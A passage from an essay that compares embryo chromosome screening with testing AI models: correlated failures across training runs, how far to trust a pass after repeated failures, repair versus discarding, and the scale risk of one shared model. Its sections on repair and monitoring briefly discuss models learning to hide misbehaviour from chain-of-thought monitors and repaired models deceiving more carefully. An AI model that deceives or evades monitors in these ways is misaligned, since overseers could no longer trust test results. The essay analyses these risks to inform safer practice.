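That agreement is partly luck, since anything from about 9 to 25 would have been unsurprising. But it suggests that these women didn't differ greatly in their underlying rates, perhaps because they were all 37 or younger and had at least three good blastocysts. In a broader group, failures would cluster in the same women. Suppose half the women in a group were under 30 and half were over 40, and their embryos were aneuploid 27% and 62% of the time, as in the Mexican figures. The average rate would be 44.5%. If each embryo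 independently had that chance of being aneuploid, 8.8% of women would have three aneuploid embryos out of three. The actual figure would be the average of 0.27³ and 0.62³, or 12.9%, and nearly all of those women would be over 40.

Training runs probably cluster much more, because they often share data, code, people and ideas about what makes a model behave well. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Repeating a run with a new random seed therefore gives the developer another candidate that is not very independent of the first.

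A pass is also less trustworthy if related runs failed earlier. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 19% or only 1% of its training ideas work. The average is 10%, as in MacDermott's example, and the test is again right 90% of the time.

| Models that have failed so far | Chance that the next model is sound | Chance that it is sound if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 38% |
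| 10 | 4% | 25% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 12% |

A pass after ten failures is worth only half as much as a pass on the first attempt, even with the same test and score. A developer who keeps trying until something passes should therefore count the failures before trusting the result. A couple whose embryos all test aneuploid can draw a similar conclusion about their next egg collection, but they can usually take their ages into account too.

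### Repair

Clinics cannot correct a flagged embryo's chromosomes, but some embryos may correct themselves by losing their abnormal cells as they grow. This could help explain why some embryos that tested mosaic have become healthy babies.

*Healthy Live Births after the Transfer of Mosaic Embryos* (Campos, Sciorio and Fleming, 2023) considers the evidence for this convincing in mice but not yet in humans. In one experiment, researchers built mouse embryos from equal numbers of normal cells and cells treated with a drug that causes chromosome errors. As the embryos grew, the share of inner cells that were abnormal fell from 56% to 44%, because abnormal cells were about twice as likely to die as normal ones. In the outer layer, most abnormal cells survived but divided more slowly.

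The human evidence is harder to interpret. In one study, 71% of embryos that tested mosaic on day five tested euploid on day 12. They might have lost their abnormal cells or never had any. When other researchers checked 21 "mosaic" embryos by a different method, they could confirm mosaicism in only one. The films by Abdelbaki and colleagues are also some evidence against rapid self-correction, because cells that came from faulty divisions stayed alive and often divided again. An embryo with the same error in every cell has no normal cells to take over.

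A developer can retrain a flagged model, but the experiments on training against a test suggest that the test that found the fault may then be useless for checking the repair. The online post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using signs of good behaviour in training more often, but concedes that doing so also partly trains models to hide misbehaviour.

In the earlier example, a developer revised 82 failing training methods until their models passed, but cured only about a quarter of the defective ones. The developer would have to cure about half for a repaired model to be as trustworthy as a new one that passed without revision. A repair could still be the better choice if it cost much less than the five or six full runs needed to find a new model that passes, or if the developer had held back a different test.

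Repair is also safer for some faults than others. If a developer trains a model to stop giving careless answers and the training doesn't work, users will probably notice. But if the fault was deliberate deception, a repaired model may give the same answers as one that has learned to deceive more carefully, which is a strong reason to discard the model rather than repair it.

### One embryo, many copies

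An embryo becomes one child, or occasionally identical twins. A developer can run the same model in millions of conversations at once, so a fault the test missed is present in all of them.

Suppose 1% of the embryos and AI models that pass testing are defective. If clinics transfer 1,000 embryos that passed, about ten will be defective, and the chance of more than 20 is under 0.2%. If 1,000 companies all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none of them has a defective model and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but the losses from embryos are spread out and predictable, while a defective model would affect every company at once. If the companies used different models with independent faults, their risk would be more like the clinics'.

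Copies of a model are also poor at checking one another's work. One copy can catch another's random mistakes, but both may miss a mistake that comes from their shared training.

Developers can partly make up for this by intervening after release. *Risk factors associated with meiotic errors in blastocysts with mosaic results* describes an unexpected pregnancy with an extra chromosome 21 after the transfer of an embryo with a low mosaic reading. In such a case, doctors can tell the parents what they found, but they can't undo the error. A developer, however, can monitor a released model, restrict what it does, or withdraw it from all its users at once. One user's report can lead to a correction for everyone, but discovering a mistake with one embryo can't help embryos that clinics have already transferred.

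Monitoring has to detect the fault first. If a monitor catches one failure in 50, it will miss an average of 49 before catching the first. That might be acceptable for flattery, but not for help with building a weapon, because withdrawing the model afterwards would be too late. The monitor may also miss the fault every time, for the same reason the original test did. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people can keep running their own copies after the developer withdraws it.

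### The word "defective"

The word "defective" is more contested for embryos than for models, partly because a sound embryo may become a person with interests of their own. Most aneuploid embryos will never become a baby, and calling them defective is mainly a prediction. But the word is also applied to embryos with Down syndrome or an extra X chromosome, which can become people. Discarding one of these embryos is a choice about which child to have, not a medical finding that it couldn't live, and people who know what the chromosome count means can still disagree about that choice.

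The relevant error rate also differs between the two cases. Patients who would welcome a child with Down syndrome need to know what share of flagged embryos can become babies, whereas a laboratory checking its equipment needs to know how often the equipment misreads the chromosomes.
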